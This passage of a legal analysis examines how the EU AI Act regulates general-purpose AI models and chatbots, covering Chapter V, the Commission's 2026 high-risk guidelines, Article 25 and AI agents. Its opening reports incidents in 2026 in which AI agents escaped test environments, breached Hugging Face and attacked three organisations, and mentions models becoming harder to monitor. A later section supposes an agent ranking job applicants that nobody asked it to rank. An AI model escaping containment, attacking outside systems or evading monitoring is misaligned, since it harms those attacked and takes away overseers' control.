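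The Commission used the powers within weeks. In August it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes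 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development. If a model is already on the market, the Commission has a fairly good argument that the provider should have assessed the risks of testing it. The argument is harder to make for an unreleased model, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

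Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter argued in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act moved the EU from reactive to proactive regulation, though they had doubts about enforcement. They are right about the text of the Act, which requires a provider to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and to look for risks before anyone suffers harm. But the Commission asked its toughest questions so far after agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

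### How much of the 2023 essay became law

Chapter V resembles the proposals of Helberger and Diakopoulos in outline, but the match is uneven.

| Proposal in the essay | Enacted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General-risk category | Chapter V gives general-purpose models their own class and duties. Chatbots and other general-purpose systems stay under the intended-purpose test. | Adopted in part |
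| Systemic-risk monitoring | Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Unlike the Digital Services Act, it does not require a yearly independent audit. | Adopted |
| Scrutiny of contract terms | Article 53 sets minimum information for companies that build on a model. Chapter V has no test of whether contract terms are fair. | Left out, apart from the duty to inform |
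| Extraction fairness | Providers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of training content. They have no duty under Article 53 to credit or pay creators. | Adopted in part |

On extraction fairness, creators can learn from the public summary that a company has used their work, if the summary is detailed enough for them to recognise it. The copyright policy partly addresses authorisation, but owners are responsible for objecting.

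The essay appeared four months before Parliament's vote. Like Chapter V, it combined duties for general-purpose AI as a class with extra monitoring for the largest models. The similarity suggests influence, but lawmakers had other sources for nearly every element. The Council's drafts on general-purpose AI went back to 2021, and the Digital Services Act, which includes systemic-risk duties, was already law. Authors' and performers' associations were lobbying for rules on training data in spring 2023. The essay also has no counterpart to the computation threshold, on which much of Chapter V depends.

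Parliament's 2023 text included an Article 28a against unfair contract terms that a large company imposes on a small one. Its resemblance to the essay's third recommendation is misleading, because the Commission's February 2022 proposal for another EU law, the Data Act, already had an article on the same subject in very similar words. Negotiators later dropped Article 28a.

The essay had readers in policy circles. Open Future discussed it in March 2023, alongside a similar argument, and Lennett quoted it as evidence of a flaw in the EU's approach, but neither was writing the law. A citation in an amendment, a committee opinion or a negotiating paper would be better evidence of influence, though even then the essay might only have supported a decision lawmakers had already made. Helberger and Diakopoulos anticipated much of the structure of Chapter V, but the timing and the resemblance are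 not enough to show that their essay caused it.

### Are model rules broad but shallow?

The French, German and Italian objection persisted after the negotiations ended. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules for general-purpose AI tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help to make decisions about people, so one law can require notice, explanation and non-discrimination from all of them. General-purpose models have no such common function. The same model may write children's stories, where the main concern is unsuitable content, or draft legal documents, where the main concerns are invented facts and leaked confidential information.

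A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves technical properties such as size and computation, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for harm. Testing has a similar weakness, because an evaluator can check a CV tool against its task, but benchmarks for general-purpose models measure broad abilities that may be a poor guide to performance in a particular job. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects, and rely on technical proxies sparingly.

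The case for regulating models themselves is that some dangers exist before anyone chooses a use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they are "not visible from any single application". For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The escaped agents of 2026 are a clearer example, because no customer had put them to any use and a law about applications would not have covered them.

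The Act also relies on computation less than the criticism implies. It uses computation to identify the models that deserve attention, and Article 55 then requires their providers to test what the models can do. That is a sensible way to deal with cyberattacks or help with weapons, where the capability itself is the danger. Wang and colleagues are largely right in the case of ranking nurses' CVs. Chapter V requires the model's provider to write documentation, but it leaves discrimination in hiring to the high-risk rules, which bind the chatbot's provider only if the chatbot counts as a high-risk system.

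### ESM3 and dangerous specialised models

Qureshi and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the test of generality leaves a dangerous model outside the rules. Their example is ESM3, a family of models for predicting and designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. This could speed up the design of vaccines, and possibly of pathogens. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

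ESM3 still seems to fall outside Chapter V. The Act does not say whether many different tasks within biology amount to "significant generality", and the Commission's guidelines suggest that they do not, because their criteria include the ability to generate language. The Commission can designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but only if they are already general-purpose. ESM3's exclusion is odd, because Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input to consider.

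The Commission says it requires language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". That is a good reason to think language models are general, but it has no bearing on whether a narrow model is safe. A more serious reply is that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, as Peppin and others think. Qureshi and colleagues cite that work, but they also cite researchers who expect AI to help attackers considerably.

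Qureshi and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the smallest ESM3, the version that anyone can download. They put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but also give it 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, or units, of training data. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token then gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below the threshold. EvolutionaryScale, the developer, reported the 1.07 × 10²⁴ figure for its biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters and which users can reach only through a filtered service. The freely available model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, would therefore probably fail the Commission's test even without the language requirement.

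There is still a gap. Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, and Annex III does not list protein design, so a specialised model of this kind can fall outside both, however dangerous it is. Lowering the computation threshold would not close the gap, and widening the definition of "general-purpose" to cover every versatile scientific tool would bring in many harmless ones. A rule based on particular dangerous capabilities, regardless of how general the model is, would address the problem better.

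## When a general-purpose system counts as high-risk, 2024 to 2026

Chapter V left chatbots themselves under the intended-purpose test. *Recital 100*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, treats a system as general-purpose if it contains a general-purpose model and can therefore serve a variety of purposes. Risk class depends instead on intended use. *Recital 52*, from the same source, says stand-alone systems are classed as high-risk "in light of their intended purpose". A company can therefore meet every duty in Chapter V and still not know whether its chatbot is high-risk when an employer uses it to rank CVs.

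The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a chatbot that its provider presents as suitable for almost any purpose is high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, criticises the draft in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

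### Changing a system's purpose

Lawmakers expected people to put general-purpose systems to high-risk uses. *Recital 85*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, states that these systems may be used as high-risk systems "by themselves" or as components of other high-risk systems. It also states that their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of the high-risk systems so that responsibilities are shared fairly. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and this one does not settle who the high-risk provider is when an employer only uses a general-purpose system through a chat window.

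The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text of the binding rule, Article 25(1)(c). Anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. The company that first sold the system stops being the provider of that specific system.

This is close to Slovenia's 2021 proposal, but the original provider now has to do more to help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act on 8 July 2026, specifies that the new provider can expect enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. It also lets authorities fine a company that withholds this help.

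The original provider does not have to supply any of this, however, if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores that instruction could have all the duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

When a recruitment firm builds a CV tool on another company's model, Article 25(4) requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. The article has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. Helberger and Diakopoulos had wanted regulators to examine whether contract terms were fair.

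### Supervision under Article 75

The 2026 amendment also changed who supervises general-purpose systems. Under Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. It also supervises systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT meets both conditions, because one company developed the system and its model, and the Commission has designated it a very large search engine.

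National authorities still supervise some systems that a company builds on its own model, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer is the provider or belongs to the same group. In the CV case, the AI Office would therefore supervise the chatbot's provider, and a national authority would supervise the employer.

That division is awkward because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that was not already high-risk. The AI Office might decide that a chatbot was not high-risk, while a national authority decided that it already was and that the employer had changed nothing. Nobody would then have the provider's duties. The two are supposed to cooperate, and a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to agree or explain why it won't.

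### What the Commission proposed in May 2026

The European Commission's draft guidelines cover intended purpose in paragraphs 10 to 14, which take up barely a page. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) counts more than 130 pages of examples in the full guidelines and infers from them that the Commission wants to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

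In paragraph 10, the Commission restates the definition of intended purpose, its two roles in the Act, and the distinction between intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, it tells providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, including the different contexts if they intend a system for several.

Paragraph 12, the one that matters for chatbots, applies when a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" in its instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising or technical documentation. Unless those materials consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

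A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning in effect promote those uses. Any limits on use should be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

Under paragraph 13, providers make the assessment themselves and authorities supervise it. Paragraph 14 notes that employers and others may become providers under Article 25. A footnote leaves the question of when that happens to separate future guidelines. This delay is unfortunate because the answer determines who is responsible whenever a chatbot is not high-risk.

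Paragraph 12 and the Council's 2022 opt-out both let a provider avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses, and both try to prevent insincere exclusions. The Council's test was whether the provider had reason to expect misuse. The Commission looks mainly at how the provider presents the product, which is easier to check because an official can compare an advertisement with the terms of service.

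The 2026 text is more lenient about misuse than the Council's draft, which required providers to take measures against misuse they learned of. Paragraph 12 contains no such duty, so it is unclear what follows if a provider words its exclusion perfectly and then discovers that thousands of employers ignore it. But the consequences of failing the test are harsher under the 2026 text. The Council would have had the Commission adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI before they applied, whereas a chatbot that is high-risk under paragraph 12 faces the ordinary requirements.

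### The chatbot that ranks CVs

In the case of the personnel manager with two hundred CVs, what the chatbot's provider has written decides who has the provider's duties.

| Provider's material | High-risk under the draft? | Who has the provider's duties? | BSA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a general assistant and does not mention hiring | Yes | The chatbot's provider | The employer |
| Presents a general assistant, but forbids hiring in the terms of service | Probably; clearly so if the advertising shows hiring | The chatbot's provider | The employer |
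| Excludes hiring and all other high-risk uses consistently | No | The employer, if its use modifies the intended purpose | The employer |

The provider's best protection used to be saying nothing about hiring, but under paragraph 12 that silence counts against it. Advertising the chatbot for writing, research and coding does not set a clear and concrete limit on its use, because these are only examples of what a general assistant can do. A provider that sold a product only for coding could fairly argue that it had set a limit.

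The effect of a disclaimer is harder to judge. If an advertisement shows a recruiter sorting applications, the terms of service will not help the provider. Many cases will be less obvious. For example, a provider might forbid use in hiring in its terms but advertise the chatbot for "any task at work", and it is unclear whether that slogan promotes hiring. The Commission's demand for coherence across all materials suggests that the disclaimer fails, but the Commission gives no example of an exclusion that would be sufficient. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) reasonably asks for such examples.

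If the exclusion is consistent, the chatbot is not high-risk, and the question is whether the employer has modified its intended purpose. Pasting in CVs does not obviously "modify" that purpose, since the employer has not changed the provider's material. If use alone counts as modification, the employer takes on a provider's duties, probably without the original provider's help, because a consistent exclusion would also release that provider from its duty to cooperate. If it does not, nobody has the provider's duties, and the applicants are no better protected than under the 2021 proposal.

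The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, asked for the Commission's guidelines to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes over the provider's responsibilities, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The promised guidelines on Article 25 are the natural place to specify this, but providers and employers need both sets of guidelines to know what their responsibilities are.

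The classification also depends on exactly what the manager asks the system to do. Article 6(3) exempts some systems within the Annex III areas, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that a person then makes. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that tools for organising CV data, finding duplicates or scheduling interviews may qualify, provided they do not affect the substance of the decision. Tools that filter, score or rank candidates typically do not qualify. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

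CDT Europe objected to examples in the draft that seemed to let human oversight take a system out of the high-risk class, because people may rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. The objection applies here even though a person still chooses whom to hire, because a manager who reads only the top ten CVs has let the chatbot reject the other 190.

### Has the Commission changed the test?

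BSA mainly objects that paragraph 12 turns the intended-purpose test into a capability test. It argues that a general-purpose system can by nature serve many purposes, and that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. Every such system would then be high-risk, and the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems would disappear.

This overstates what the Commission asks for. Paragraph 12 concerns limits stated in the provider's own material, which any company can write. It does not require the provider to make high-risk use impossible. Two chatbots with identical capabilities could fall into different classes because one company advertised to personnel departments and the other excluded them, whereas a capability test would put both in the same class. To avoid the high-risk class, the provider mainly has to give up selling to those departments.

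BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and reasonably foreseeable uses. This would achieve less than BSA seems to hope, because the preceding sentence would still make a system high-risk if the provider presents it broadly and sets no consistent limits. Without the reference to feasibility, that rule might even apply to chatbots that perform the high-risk task poorly.

A better objection is that the definition of intended purpose covers a use "as specified" by the provider, and a provider that never mentions hiring has hardly specified that use. The Commission also seems to apply its own distinction between intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse inconsistently. Ranking CVs with a writing assistant looks like reasonably foreseeable misuse, which paragraph 10 excludes from the intended purpose, yet under paragraph 12 the same foreseeability helps to bring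 it within that purpose.

The Commission can answer that a provider who offers a product for any task has specified many uses, including hiring, so an employer who uses it to hire is not misusing it. On this view, only a use outside the provider's description is misuse. That seems right for a chatbot advertised for everything, but less convincing for one whose provider names a few harmless tasks and does not list any exclusions.

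The 2026 amendment gives the critics an argument that is not in BSA's papers. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, or if the system's design or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's lawmakers did not write a similar test, based on what a system can do, for Annex III, so a court might conclude that they wanted to keep the narrower intended-purpose test there.

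The ban also partly addresses Helberger and Diakopoulos's objection. An image generator that can make fake nudes from anyone's photograph is dangerous even if its provider intended it for harmless uses, and for that one kind of harm, the provider's intention no longer determines how EU law treats the system. This approach would be difficult to extend to hiring. Providers can block abuse material outright because nobody needs a chatbot to produce it, but employers may use one to rank applicants if they follow the rules.

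### The dispute over Article 25

BSA also argues that paragraph 12 contradicts Article 25. In its view, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use changes the system's purpose and should be solely responsible for the result. The original provider may be unable to see or control what its customers do.

Recital 85 gives this some support, because it describes the provider of a general-purpose system cooperating with the providers of high-risk systems, as if these were usually different companies. But Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and it does not determine which systems those are. Lawmakers would have had no reason to write "which has not been classified as high-risk" after "a general-purpose AI system" if no such system could be high-risk from the start. Paragraph 12 and Article 25 are therefore compatible, although Article 25(1)(c)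 would apply to fewer general-purpose systems under the Commission's reading.

DLA Piper takes a position between the two. It claims that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose. This misreads the Act, because Article 3(12) refers to the use intended by the provider. But DLA Piper accurately describes the effect of paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless their providers take clear steps to exclude them. It adds that many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Those providers have little basis for objecting that the Commission invented a purpose for them, since they advertised it themselves.

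The presumption makes good practical sense because the provider writes the material, earns money from the broad claims in it and knows more about the system than any customer. If silence or a sentence of small print kept a chatbot out of the high-risk class, every provider would choose one or the other, and the duties would fall on employers who cannot inspect the training data. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), however, warns that companies outside the high-risk areas may have to support their customers' compliance, and recommends clear limits on that obligation.

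The Commission's draft gives less help with the requirements themselves. If a chatbot's intended purpose includes every use in Annex III, its provider has to meet the requirements for each of those uses. Helberger and Diakopoulos feared this over-regulation in 2023, and the draft's general principles contain nothing that would reduce it.

Most providers would presumably respond by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, which may be what the Commission wants. This could work out well if employers then bought tools tested for hiring, but it would work out badly if they kept pasting CVs into the chatbot, now against its provider's instructions.

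### AI agents

All of this assumes that somebody chooses the high-risk use. That assumption is less reliable for an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. A manager might tell an agent to fill a nursing vacancy, and the agent could write an advertisement, collect applications, score them and invite five people to interview. The agent would then have ranked the applicants, even though the provider never mentioned ranking and the manager never asked for it and may not know that it happened.

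It is unclear who has modified the intended purpose here. Article 25(1)(c) refers to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and the agent is none of these. One could say that the manager chose the purpose by asking for a hire. That argument works for an instruction so close to recruitment, but it would be weaker if the manager had asked the agent to "deal with my inbox" and the inbox contained job applications.

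Paragraph 12 handles this somewhat better than a test based on the user's choice would, because it applies to the provider's material before anyone gives the agent a task. If a provider advertises an agent as able to take over office work, the agent would be high-risk from the start. A written exclusion would be less reliable for an agent than for a chatbot, though, because the agent itself may take the excluded step. The provider would need to build the agent to stop and ask before scoring people.

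The Commission proposes that a component that is exempt on its own should lose its exemption when it is part of a larger system that influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. DLA Piper says this would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting one function among several tools. BSA also objects that the maker of a harmless component could become responsible for what strangers build with it. An agent can select other software while it works, so the maker may not even have a customer who decided to combine the tools.

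Agentic AI appears in the 2026 amendment only in a new annex of codes for what outside assessment bodies are competent to check. The annex lists it among "other emerging AI technologies" and gives no rule for determining an agent's purpose.

### Dates and the status of the guidelines

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

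High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended Act ties the cut-off for this exemption to the new starting dates, whereas the Commission's draft still gave 2 August 2026. A chatbot launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt at first, but probably not for long, because providers often replace the models inside their chatbots and a new model looks like a significant change.

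The guidelines appear to still be in draft in early December 2026, with paragraph 12 unchanged since the Commission published it in May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and BSA was still pressing for changes in September. Even a final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.
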